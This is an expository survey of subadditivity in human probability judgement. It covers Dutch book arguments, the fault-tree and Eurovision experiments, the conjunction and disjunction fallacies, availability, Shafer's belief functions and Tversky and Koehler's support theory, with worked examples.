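# Subadditivity and the conflation of events: why people's judgements of disjunctions depart from additive probability

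## Additive probability and the ways judgements break it

Subadditivity is the tendency to judge an event less likely than the sum of the probabilities given to its parts. A well-known example comes from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). Some participants put the probability that a death in the United States is due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. These estimates sum to 73%, even though the three categories together cover exactly the same deaths as "natural causes".

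Psychologists have studied gaps of this kind since the 1970s, among both laypeople and experts. They have explained them by what the wording of a question brings to mind, the number of options in a list, and noise in memory. More recent work in decision theory attributes them to people mistaking one event for another. All of these accounts start from the same problem with the probabilities people give, and stating it requires some terminology.

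An event is a set of possible outcomes, and it happens if the actual outcome is in the set. If one death is drawn at random from a year's records, "natural causes" names the set of all natural deaths that could be drawn. A description is the words used to name an event, and one event can have many descriptions. Brenner and Koehler's *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (1999) gives the example of a presidential election, in which "the Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" can name the same event. The disjunction of two events, "A or B", is the event that at least one of them happens. Events are exclusive if no outcome belongs to more than one of them.

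Probability theory rests on three basic axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. No probability is negative. A tautology has probability 1. And for exclusive events

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

which is the rule of additivity. Two applications of it cover the deaths, so that the probability of a natural death has to equal the probabilities of cancer, heart attack and other natural causes added up. If the cases are exhaustive as well as exclusive, meaning that one of them must happen, they have to total exactly 100%. The chances of five films nominated for a single Oscar are an example.

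The additive rule applies to mutually exclusive events. If events can happen together, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so the parts can correctly sum to more than the whole. If one death could count as both a cancer death and a heart-attack death, a total of 73% for the parts and 58% for the whole might be consistent with probability theory. These judgements violate it only because each death is counted under a single cause.

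Judgements are subadditive if they assign the whole a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities of its parts, as in the deaths example, where the gap is 15 points. They are superadditive if they assign the whole a higher probability than that sum. If somebody judges two exclusive events to be 20% and 25% likely, and their disjunction to be 60% likely, those judgements are superadditive by 15 points.

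The axioms assign probabilities to sets, so they also implicitly require probability to be extensional. This means that an event's probability depends only on which event someone means, not on how they describe it. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, give the example of "death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident". Anyone who understands English can see that these describe the same deaths. In the election example, though, a voter who doesn't know the incumbent's party may sensibly give the two descriptions different probabilities, because as far as she knows they name different events. It is fair to demand extensionality only when the person knows that the descriptions match or could work it out from the words.

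### Why a subadditive set of prices loses money

The standard argument that such judgements are mistaken treats them as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event 58% likely should consider 58 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell the ticket. Now suppose a trader's own judgements match the four averages from the deaths question. She buys tickets on the three parts for 18, 22 and 33 cents, a total of 73 cents, and sells a ticket on the whole for 58 cents.

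| Actual cause of death | Her three tickets pay her | She pays on the ticket she sold | Net, including the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $1 | $1 | −15 cents |
| Heart attack | $1 | $1 | −15 cents |
| Another natural cause | $1 | $1 | −15 cents |
| Any unnatural cause | $0 | $0 | −15 cents |

What she collects and what she owes cancel in every row, so she loses 15 cents whatever the cause of death. In general, if p and q are her prices for two exclusive events and r is her price for their disjunction, she is certain to lose (p + q) − r whenever r is smaller than p + q. If r is larger, so that her prices are superadditive, her opponent reverses the trades, and she sells the parts, buys the whole and loses r − (p + q). If the events are also exhaustive, her opponent doesn't need a ticket on the whole. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who is 51% sure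 of a statement and 51% sure of its denial pays $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1.

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and trace the argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it almost in passing in a 1926 essay. The argument also requires that people who obey the probability axioms can avoid a sure loss, because otherwise the threat of one would be no reason to respect additivity. Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955 that prices which obey the axioms never permit a Dutch book, at least when the number of bets is finite.

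Taken literally, as a warning about money, this argument doesn't prove much. The trader can refuse to bet. She may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit her, and one who accidentally took the opposite side of all four trades would give her a sure gain of 15 cents. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, also points to the assumptions needed to get from beliefs to prices. One is that a person buys and sells at the same price. Another is that the value of a package of bets is the sum of the values of its bets, which can fail for good reasons. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home has little use for one ticket that pays fifty cents but plenty of use for two. Her ticket prices may then be non-additive even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs.

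The loss is better read as only a symptom. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who developed the argument, both took a violation of the axioms to be a kind of inconsistency. The three part tickets together pay the same as the one whole ticket in every possible case, yet the trader values them differently. This reading applies even though no participant in the deaths study ever bought a ticket, but the inconsistent values must belong to one person.

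### Averages and individuals

In the deaths study, the 58% and the 73% are averages from different people, so no single participant need have held all four numbers, and the trader who loses 15 cents is hypothetical. Two people who disagree can produce the same arithmetic. If Ann thinks natural causes account for 58% of deaths, and Bob's own consistent figures add up to 73%, a third party can profit by buying a bet on natural causes from Ann and selling it to Bob, even though neither has made an error of logic.

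A comparison between groups is still evidence about additivity if participants were randomly assigned to questions. Suppose every participant would have given additive answers if asked all four questions, and the same answers whichever group they were in. Averaging preserves sums, so the mean for the whole would equal the sum of the means for the parts, apart from sampling error. A gap too large to be sampling error implies that some participants would have given non-additive answers, but not how many. An average shortfall of 15 points could come from everyone being 15 points short, or from three people in ten being 50 points short while the other seven are additive.

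To show that an individual's judgements violate additivity, the same person must judge the whole and every part, on the same evidence and without a change of mind in between. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, came close to this. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that some college students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. Every participant judged the probability of all four majors for each course. The four probabilities should total 100%, but only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less.

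To avoid hinting that the answers ought to add up, the experimenters changed the fictional student's first name from one major to the next. Strictly speaking, then, each participant judged four different students. Tickets on four students might pay anything from nothing to $4, so there is no Dutch book. The totals are inconsistent only for someone who gives equal chances to students about whom he knows the same things. That assumption is hard to deny here, since the participants knew only each student's name and course.

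In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) avoids this problem because his participants all judged the whereabouts of one man. He showed 32 experienced planners of search-and-rescue operations a map and a fictional report of a lost deer hunter. Each planner first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the marked search area. Half of them then judged the five segments of the area one by one, and the other half judged five ways in which the hunter could have left it. For 25 of the 32 planners, the parts totalled more than the whole they had judged first. Those who judged the segments had given the search area 82% on average, and their segments totalled 107%. Those who judged the ways out had given "outside" 19%, and their five scenarios totalled 72%, though with a very wide spread between individuals.

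The planners' view of the whole shifted a little as they went through the map, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. When Hill asked for the two general figures again at the end, the average for the search area was 85% in the group whose segments had come to 107%, and the average for "outside" was 22% in the group whose scenarios had come to 72%.

### Three failures under one name

Writers on these experiments often conflate three errors: violating additivity, violating extensionality, and judging a disjunction less probable than one of its members.

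Judgements can break additivity even when they don't depend on how events are described. If someone always reports the square root of the correct probability, they will judge two mutually exclusive events with probabilities of 25% to be 50% likely each, which adds up to 100%. But they will judge the disjunction, which has a probability of 50%, to be only about 71% likely. These judgements are still extensional, since they depend only on the event, and they never rank an event below one it contains.

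Extensionality fails when a person assigns one event different probabilities under different descriptions, such as giving "death due to an accident" a lower probability than a longer phrase that lists the accidents. This failure doesn't involve adding probabilities. In betting terms, the person has put two prices on the same ticket, which is harder to excuse than non-additive prices. Needing a bus fare can explain why two tickets are worth more together than apart, but not why one ticket is worth more under a longer description.

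Either of these two failures could have raised the total from 58% to 73%. The participants who judged the parts saw a fuller description of natural deaths, and they also gave three separate numbers, which someone else then added. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to ask for one number for the whole under its long description, "cancer, heart attack or some other natural cause". An answer of 58% would mean that the excess came entirely from the adding, while 73% would mean that it came entirely from the wording.

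The remaining failure is to judge "A or B" less likely than A alone, which psychologists call the disjunction fallacy. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, illustrate the rule it breaks. A man who is confident that his bicycle is outside his flat in Paris should be at least as confident that it is outside his flat in Paris or in Timbuktu. Adding Timbuktu raises the probability by almost nothing, but cannot lower it. People who give A 60% and "A or B" 50% lose at least 10 cents by buying a ticket on A and selling one on "A or B", and $1.10 if B happens without A. When A and B are exclusive, the fallacy is an extreme case of subadditivity, in which the whole is judged less likely than one of its parts. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found the fallacy to be very common. The deaths example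 does not show it, because the 58% given to the whole is well above the 33% given to the largest part.

None of these failures shows which judgement is wrong. Cruz and colleagues call judgements "coherent" when they conform to the axioms, so coherence depends on how a person's judgements relate to each other, whereas accuracy depends on how a judgement relates to the world. If the recorded share of natural deaths was 58%, the people who judged the parts overestimated them. If it was 73%, the people who judged the whole left something out. If it was 90%, both groups guessed too low, and the sum of the parts was the better guess. A person can also be coherent but very inaccurate, by giving the three parts 5%, 5% and 10% and the whole 20%. We can be certain without records that some of the parts are too high only if exclusive parts sum to more than 100%. The average total of 107% for Hill's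 five segments is such a case, since one hunter cannot be in two segments at once. Even then, the planners' 82% for the whole area may have been too high, too low or right.

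## Early experiments on listed and unlisted possibilities (1974 to 1993)

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use them for hazards such as nuclear power, where the record of accidents is too short to show how often they happen. Whoever draws the tree has to choose which causes get their own branch. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people who read such a diagram notice what it leaves out, using the example of a car that won't start.

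### A car that will not start

The experimenters asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause on a tree diagram. The full tree named six kinds of problem and ended with a seventh branch, "all other problems". Two more groups saw a pruned tree, with only three of the six causes and the same final branch. The experimenters warned every group that the named causes probably did not cover everything, and told them to make their figures total 100. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the average answers, shown here as percentages.

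| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not listed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not listed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not listed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not listed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
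| "All other problems" if it had absorbed the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" covers the starting system, the ignition, mischief and whatever the last branch covered in the full tree, so it should get their combined probability. Students who saw those four separately gave them 46.8% in total, while students who saw them as one category gave them 14.0%. The judgements are therefore subadditive by almost 33 points, even though every participant's figures added up to 100.

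The lost points went to the causes still on the chart, almost exactly in proportion to their shares in the full tree. Removing the three branches from the full-tree column and scaling the rest up to total 100% gives the battery 43.2%, the fuel system 31.6%, other engine problems 12.4% and "all other problems" 12.8%. Each figure is within two points of the answer from students who saw the first pruned tree, so as a group they responded much as if the deleted causes did not exist. Students with the second pruned tree allowed a little more for what was missing. They gave their last branch 22.7%, compared with 16.7% from scaling up, but that is still far below 61.1%, even though their chart left out the battery.

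A second experiment repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure, from any cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) recall in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that when the researchers asked people how complete the tree was, the ratings were about the same for the full tree and for a tree missing half of the causes.

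Fischhoff and colleagues also split branches without removing anything, for instance by dividing the ignition system into the ignition proper and the distribution system. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems when they appeared as two branches than as one, so a branch that drew 20 failures in 100 would draw about 26 if split. Adding detail underneath the branches changed the estimates very little.

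The researchers repeated the pruning experiment with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%, but they needed to give it 44.1% to match the first group. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing points to the last branch, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups are too small to say whether expertise helped, but it clearly didn't prevent the error.

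The pruning result can be read more charitably. The instructions introduced the named causes as major ones, so a student who trusts the chart has some reason to keep the last branch small. People may also disagree about which branch a given fault belongs to. Kolzow and a co-author (1994) tested both ideas in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying the credibility of the cover story and observing how people sorted causes into branches. Separately, they asked people to come up with causes themselves. They concluded that the main problem was which causes came to mind, and that ambiguity about the branches sometimes made it worse. Neither distrust nor ambiguity would explain why people showed so little concern when they completed a chart with no battery branch.

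### Winners that add up to more than one

The car experiment required totals of 100, so people could give too much to some possibilities only by giving too little to others. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen let people give any numbers they liked. In studies from 1974 onwards, he found that the chances people give to a full set of exclusive outcomes often total far more than 100%. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2000) lists his papers among several with this result for three or more outcomes, and notes that totals for two outcomes are usually about 100%.

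In his most vivid example, recounted by Riege, Sulutvedt and Teigen (2014) in *Format dependent probabilities*, he asked 31 students to estimate the chances of winning the Eurovision Song Contest for each of 20 countries. The average estimate was 27.7% per country, which adds up to about 554%. Only three students gave figures that totalled 100%.

In 2009 a Norwegian television programme about everyday mathematics tried the same thing with four pop musicians and disc jockeys, who listened to the 20 songs in the final. Their estimates added up to 790%, 560%, 295% and 975%. The following year, four new experts judged 25 countries, and their totals ranged from 186% to 1,301%. These were not experiments, and the experts thought the programme was testing their ear for music. Still, their average estimate per song was 32.7% in the first year and 31.3% in the second, close to the students' figure.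 People seem to have judged each song's chance by how promising it was, with little regard for how many others were competing. If so, the total grows with the length of the list.

### The conjunction fallacy

Meanwhile Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were studying a more basic rule, called the extension rule. If every outcome in one event is also in another, the first event cannot be more probable than the second. The rule does not involve adding probabilities, and it implies that "A and B" can never be more probable than A.

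Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave participants a sketch of a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Recent decision theorists describe this as a failure to see that one statement implies the other.

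People with advanced training also make the error. The participants ranged from undergraduates without any statistics to doctoral students in decision science, and in all 12 comparisons the conjunction had a better average rank than its less likely member. But Charness, Karni and Levin found that the error was less common when they paid people modestly for a correct answer, and much less common when people could consult each other.

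Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. They had asked a separate group of 88 undergraduates how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and 85% put the feminist bank teller between the feminist and the bank teller. That order is sensible for resemblance, since a detail that suits Linda improves the match, but it is a mistake as a ranking of probabilities.

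### The disjunction fallacy

The disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" less likely than A, also breaks the extension rule. Before 1989, two studies had reported substantial violations and three had reported few. Carlson and Yates ran two experiments to settle how common the fallacy is. The two events in each pair could both happen, so the experiments tested the extension rule and not additivity.

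In the first experiment, 101 law-office clients, students and university staff each ranked four events by probability: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". One pair concerned the price of American cars and the Detroit Tigers baseball team. Between 55% and 73% of participants wrongly ranked "A or B" below at least one of its members, depending on the pair and on whether both events were meant to seem likely or unlikely. The second experiment used 174 psychology students and new pairs, and replaced "A and B" with another disjunction in case the conjunction had distracted people. The error rate rose to over 80%.

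In ordinary speech, "or" often means "one or the other, but not both", as when a child may have cake or ice cream. "A or B, but not both" can be less probable than A, so participants who read "or" this way may not have been making an error. Carlson and Yates therefore gave some of the students the wording "A or B, or both", and the errors followed the same pattern.

Ties don't explain all of the errors. The rankings did not allow ties, and if A is nearly certain and B nearly impossible, "A or B" is hardly more probable than A. But a person who thinks the two equally likely and picks the order at random will be wrong only half of the time, and in the second experiment between 74% and 89% of people erred in each condition.

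Carlson and Yates proposed that people average. In their model each event has an index L, which is positive if the person thinks the event likely and negative if unlikely. For a disjunction,

L(A or B) = w × L(A) + (1 − w) × L(B),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. One of their pairs combined a top-ten finish for Bill Cosby's television show with a peace treaty between Syria and Israel. Suppose that a student's index is +3 for the show and −2 for the treaty. With equal weights, "the show or the treaty" gets +0.5, so it ranks above the treaty but below the show. An average always falls between the things it averages, so the model predicts exactly one error per problem unless A and B are tied. For "and", Carlson and Yates had earlier proposed that people add the two indices. The student's index for "the show and the treaty" is then +1, above the treaty on its own, which reproduces the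 Linda error. They suggested that "and" sounds like reinforcement and "or" like compromise.

The results fit the model fairly well. One error was the most common outcome in eight of the nine conditions of the second experiment. For the television and treaty pair, 78% of the students who considered one event likely and the other unlikely made exactly one error. But many people made a double error, ranking "A or B" below both of its members, and an average of two values cannot be lower than both. Ties between A and B could produce some double errors by chance. Ties cannot explain the double errors on a pair about the actress Bo Derek and Soviet troops in Afghanistan, which 34% of the students made even though they called one event likely and the other unlikely. Carlson and Yates accept that their model does not cover all of the data and that people switch between several methods. In *An account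 of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that people start from the likelier member of an "or" and adjust from there.

The same fallacy appears without the word "or". Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, gave people short descriptions of a case and a list of seven categories to which it might belong. The lists contained nested pairs, such as Brazil and South American country, or physics and natural science. "South American country" is an implicit disjunction (Brazil or Argentina or Peru and so on), so ranking Brazil as more probable than South American country breaks the extension rule.

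Their design separated the fallacy from legitimate reasons for preferring the narrower category. One group ranked the categories by probability and another by willingness to bet on them, and in both groups it was an error to rank Brazil above South America. A third group ranked them by which they would predict, and someone making a prediction may reasonably want to be informative as well as likely to be right. A fourth group ranked them by how well they suited the case, and no rule of logic requires the broader category to suit it better. All four groups ranked the narrower category first about equally often, so, as with Linda, people who should have been judging probability answered as if they were judging fit.

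### Availability and what it leaves open

Fischhoff and colleagues had explained the fault-tree results differently, by availability, an idea Tversky and Kahneman introduced in 1973. According to this idea, people judge an event to be likely or frequent if instances of it are easy to recall or imagine. This often works, because common things do come to mind more easily, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

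Tversky and Kahneman gave students one minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", or seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also of the second, but students listed an average of 6.4 words when asked for the "ing" ending and only 2.9 when asked for "n" in sixth place. Other participants estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain, and their median answers were 13.4 and 4.7 respectively. The "ing" ending is a much better prompt for memory than a letter near the end, and people gave higher estimates for the kind of word that was easier to recall.

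On this explanation, the word "battery" makes a driver think of flat batteries, while "all other problems" brings almost nothing to mind. The explanation also fits the example of natural deaths in the previous section, where "cancer" and "heart attack" bring particular illnesses to mind.

Availability explains other results less convincingly. It can account for forgotten alternatives, but Teigen's students had all 20 countries in front of them and still gave them probabilities of winning that added up to 550%. Splitting the ignition branch raised its share even though it revealed little that was hidden. If reminders were all that mattered, adding detail under a branch should have raised its share too, but it barely did. Availability also doesn't explain why totals come out near 100% for two outcomes but not for three, and it gives no formula for predicting the size of the gap. Support theory,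 introduced in 1994, was meant to supply one by assigning evidence to descriptions.

Later experiments suggest that part of the excess arises because people don't compare the options. In Riege and Teigen's *Additivity neglect in probability estimates* (2013), people who wrote their own numbers gave additive answers more often than people who marked rating scales. Riege and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they judged sets of four or five outcomes, including reasons why a car won't start. Students who produced their own numbers looked back and forth between the options about twice as often as students who used scales, and 53% of their answers totalled 100%, compared with 15% in the scale group. With dice and lotteries, where the chances can be calculated, most answers in both groups were additive.

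### Why belief functions did not help

A formal theory of non-additive belief was available to psychologists from 1976, when the statistician Glenn Shafer published his theory of belief functions. The theory allows a person to commit some belief to a group of causes without dividing it among them. Narens (2003) names it among the accounts of evidence that additive probability excludes.

Suppose a mechanic's tests give weight 0.3 to a fault in the battery, 0.2 to a fault in the fuel system, and the remaining 0.5 to a fault in one or the other, without indicating which. Shafer's degree of belief in an event is the sum of all the weight that falls entirely within it. The mechanic therefore has belief 0.3 in the battery, 0.2 in the fuel system and 1.0 in "battery or fuel system", so the beliefs in the two parts add up to half the belief in the whole.

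In the theory, the beliefs in two exclusive events A and B can never add up to more than the belief in "A or B". Any weight that falls within A or within B also falls within "A or B", and no weight can fall within both A and B. The belief in "A or B" therefore includes all the weight given to each event, plus any weight left undivided between them. This makes belief functions superadditive or, at the limit, additive, but the students with the pruned tree gave the whole 14.0% and its parts 46.8%.

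Shafer's theory has a companion measure, plausibility, which counts all of the weight that does not rule an event out. Unlike belief, plausibility can total more for separate events than for the events together. The battery has plausibility 0.8 and the fuel system 0.7, which total 1.5, while the two together have 1.0. But these are the only two possibilities in the example, and people's answers for two outcomes usually total about 100%, not 150%. Both measures are also extensional, so neither can give one set of ignition faults a larger share merely because it occupies two branches. As Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, belief functions obey the extension rule, as ordinary probability does, so they cannot make Brazil more credible than South America.

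## Support theory: probability attached to descriptions (1994 to 1999)

Belief functions still assign a degree of belief to an event, however it is described. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler instead attached probability to descriptions of events. A person can therefore give "natural causes" one probability and a list of natural causes another, while drawing on the same medical knowledge. The theory combines a formula that converts evidence into a probability with an inequality that limits how much evidence is credited to a general description.

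### Support and the ratio formula

The theory gives every description A a support value s(A), a positive number for how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. Support can come from data, such as homicide figures, or from an impression. In the 1994 paper's examples, quoted in Narens's *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, a person may judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well he matches the stereotype (representativeness), or judge the chance of an oil spill by how easily similar accidents come to mind (availability). Support can also come from arguments, such as the thought that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime. The theory treats representativeness and availability as ways of producing support, whereas earlier work had treated them as complete explanations of people's judgements.

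Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Here A describes the focal event and B the alternative. If A has support 3 and B has support 1, the judged probability of A is 75%. Support values of 30 and 10 give the same probability, because only the ratio matters.

The inequality concerns descriptions that cover several cases. An explicit disjunction names exclusive cases and joins them with "or", as in "Ann majors in either a biological or a physical science". An implicit disjunction covers the same event without listing anything, as in "Ann majors in a natural science". If A is the implicit description and A₁ and A₂ are its cases, the 1994 theory assumes

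s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Replacing a general description with a list of its cases can therefore add support but never remove it. Brenner and Koehler use the example of "Joe will fly to Miami this year", which can be unpacked into flying there for business or for pleasure. Suppose the short description has support 1 and "Joe will not fly to Miami this year" has support 3. The judged probability of the flight is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If mentioning business and pleasure raises the support for the flight to 1.5, the probability becomes 1.5/4.5, or 33%. If the question instead spells out what Joe might do other than fly to Miami, raising support for the alternative from 3 to 5, the probability of the flight drops to 1/6, or 17%. In the experiments in *Support Theory*, judged probability went up when the researchers unpacked the focal event and down when they unpacked the alternative.

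Koehler and colleagues suggest two reasons why unpacking adds support. A list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, which is the availability explanation of the fault-tree results. It may also make possibilities they already knew about more prominent, which could explain why people attributed more failures to the ignition system when it occupied two branches.

The inequality sets an upper limit on the support for a general description but no lower limit. "South American country" can have less support than "Brazil", so the theory allows the disjunction fallacy that belief functions exclude, though it does not predict when the fallacy will occur. In the 1994 version, the fallacy cannot occur with an explicit list of exclusive cases, because the support for "Brazil or another South American country" is a sum that includes the support for "Brazil".

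### Why two answers total 100% and three total more

Binary complementarity follows directly from the formula. If one group judges A rather than B and another judges B rather than A, the answers add up to

s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)) + s(B)/(s(A) + s(B)) = 1.

The two descriptions need not be equally detailed. The judged probabilities of "economics" and "some social science other than economics" should total 100% even if the vaguer description gets far too little support, as long as both questions use the same two descriptions.

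With three exclusive and exhaustive cases, A, B and C, each question has a different alternative. When people judge A, the alternative is the residual "not A", which packs B and C together. Its support is at most s(B) + s(C), so we can write it as w × [s(B) + s(C)], where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Then

P(A, not A) = s(A) / (s(A) + w × [s(B) + s(C)]) ≥ s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C)).

The same step applies to B and to C, each with its own weight. The three fractions on the right have the same denominator and add up to 1, so the three judged probabilities add up to at least 1, and to more than 1 if any weight is below 1.

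For example, three rivals for a job might each have support 2. When someone judges one rival's chances, the other two are packed into the residual. If those two count at half weight, their joint support is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so each rival's probability is 2/(2 + 2) = 50% and the three probabilities total 150%. At full weight, their joint support is 4, so each rival's probability is 2/(2 + 4) = 33% and the total is 100%.

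For n equally supported rivals, the same calculation gives a total of n/(1 + (n − 1)w). When w is 0.5, five rivals total 167% and twenty total 190%, and the total stays below 200% however many rivals there are. Teigen's students, who gave 20 Eurovision countries an average of 27.7% each, must have discounted the residual much more heavily. If all the countries had equal support, a weight of about 0.14 would produce this average, so each of the other 19 countries counted for about a seventh of what it would have on its own.

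We can apply the theory to the fault trees in a similar way if we assume that people divided the 100 delayed trips in proportion to support. People given the full tree assigned 46.8 trips to "all other problems" and the causes missing from the first pruned tree, and 53.3 to the remaining causes. People given that pruned tree assigned 14.0 trips to the same causes under the single label "all other problems", and 86 to the rest. The label therefore had 0.19 of the support that its contents had when listed. The same calculation gives 0.19 for the second pruned tree, which left out different causes, including the battery. For the garage mechanics given the first pruned tree, it gives about 0.35. The two groups of students could agree by chance, but it is encouraging that one weight describes both trees when the share of the last branch was so different (14.0% and 22.7%).

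Judgements that set one single case against another typically total 100%, although Brenner and Koehler cite a few studies that found exceptions. They use this finding to reject a simpler explanation for high totals, that people overrate whatever they are asked about. If everybody added 10 points to the focal event, three equal rivals would total 130%, but two would also total more than 100%, at 120%. On Brenner and Koehler's account, the excess comes from packing the other cases together, which cannot happen when there are only two cases.

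### The experiments of 1994

According to support theory, packing could reduce support in two places in the deaths study. The focal event was packed for participants who judged "natural causes", which lowers the answer. For those who judged "cancer", the alternative was packed, because the residual included every other way of dying, and this raises the answer. Both effects widen the gap between the 58% for the whole and the 73% total for its parts, so we cannot tell from the gap alone how much each contributed.

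The researchers also divided the causes of death more finely, into seven parts. The theory implies that a finer division should produce a larger excess, because people directly judge more of the cases that had been packed together. The excess was larger with seven parts than with three.

They also varied the question, asking some participants for the probability that a single death had a certain cause and others for the frequency of that cause among all deaths. The two answers should match if the single death is drawn at random. Subadditivity appeared in both forms, but *Support Theory* reports that it was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. One plausible reason is that people asked about a whole population tend to picture separate groups of deaths that must add up to a fixed total, whereas people asked about one person tend to consider only how well a single cause fits.

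Participants may also take a question as a hint. When asked how likely it is that a death was due to a heart attack, they might reasonably infer that the experimenter had a reason for picking heart attacks, and raise their estimates. If so, support theory would not be needed to explain the high totals.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each participant to estimate the percentage of couples with exactly as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. A person whose number ended in 4 judged couples with four children, and knew that nobody had chosen four for a reason. The estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%. The correct total is slightly below 100%, since no digit stands for ten or more children.

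This is good evidence that subadditivity doesn't depend on hints, though hints may still enlarge it in other experiments. The estimates came from different people, but assigning people to questions by a telephone digit is almost as good as assigning them at random. The question also asked for a percentage of couples, which is a frequency, so asking about frequencies reduces subadditivity without removing it.

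### A list gets less support than its items (1997)

The 1994 theory assumed that the support of an explicit list equals the summed support of its items. Someone who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" should then find as much evidence for the phrase as for the two kinds of homicide taken one at a time. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, gave examples in which this fails. They replaced the equality with another inequality. If H is homicide, Hₐ is homicide by an acquaintance and Hₛ is homicide by a stranger, the revised theory assumes

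s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ).

The left inequality, implicit subadditivity, means that a general description has at most as much support as a list of its cases. The right inequality, explicit subadditivity, means that a list has at most as much support as its items have combined when people evaluate them separately.

An invented example shows how the two versions differ. Suppose we know that a death was either a homicide or an accident. Let the support be 4 for the bare word "homicide", 3 for homicide by an acquaintance, 2 for homicide by a stranger and 5 for an accident. In the 1994 version, the support for a list is the sum of its items' support. For the 1997 version, suppose that the support for every list is a tenth less than that sum.

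| Question | 1994 version | 1997 version |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide, rather than an accident | 44% | 44% |
| Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger, rather than an accident | 50% | 47% |
| Each kind of homicide in its own question, against a list of the other kind and accidents, with the two answers added | 50% | 54% |

The first row is calculated as 4/(4 + 5). In the second, the list has support 5 in the 1994 version and 4.5 in the 1997 version. In the last row, the 1997 version gives 3/(3 + 6.3) = 32% for the acquaintance and 2/(2 + 7.2) = 22% for the stranger. In the 1994 version, the whole gap between 44% and 50% comes from the wording. In the 1997 version, the wording accounts for 3 percentage points of the gap and adding up separate answers accounts for the other 7.

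Rottenstreich and Tversky proposed two mechanisms for the loss. The first is repacking. A reader who sees "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may notice that the two phrases cover all homicides and judge homicide in general, so the list gets no more support than the short description did. The second is anchoring, in which people start from one value and adjust it too little. A reader might start with the support of 3 for an acquaintance, raise it to allow for strangers, and stop at 4 or 4.5 instead of the full sum of 5.

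If people repack the list completely, it gets exactly the support of the general description, however low that is. If they anchor on one item and adjust, the list gets more support than that item but less than the sum of the support for all the items. Anchoring resembles Fisk and colleagues' account of "or", in which people start from the likelier event and adjust. Neither mechanism operates when people judge each item in a separate question, because they have no list to repack and no running estimate to adjust.

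Rottenstreich and Tversky did find that people judge "homicide" less likely, compared with accidental death, than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", so wording can matter on its own. But Narens considers the evidence for this effect much weaker across the literature than the evidence that separate answers add up to more than the answer for a list. He calls the latter sizeable and robust.

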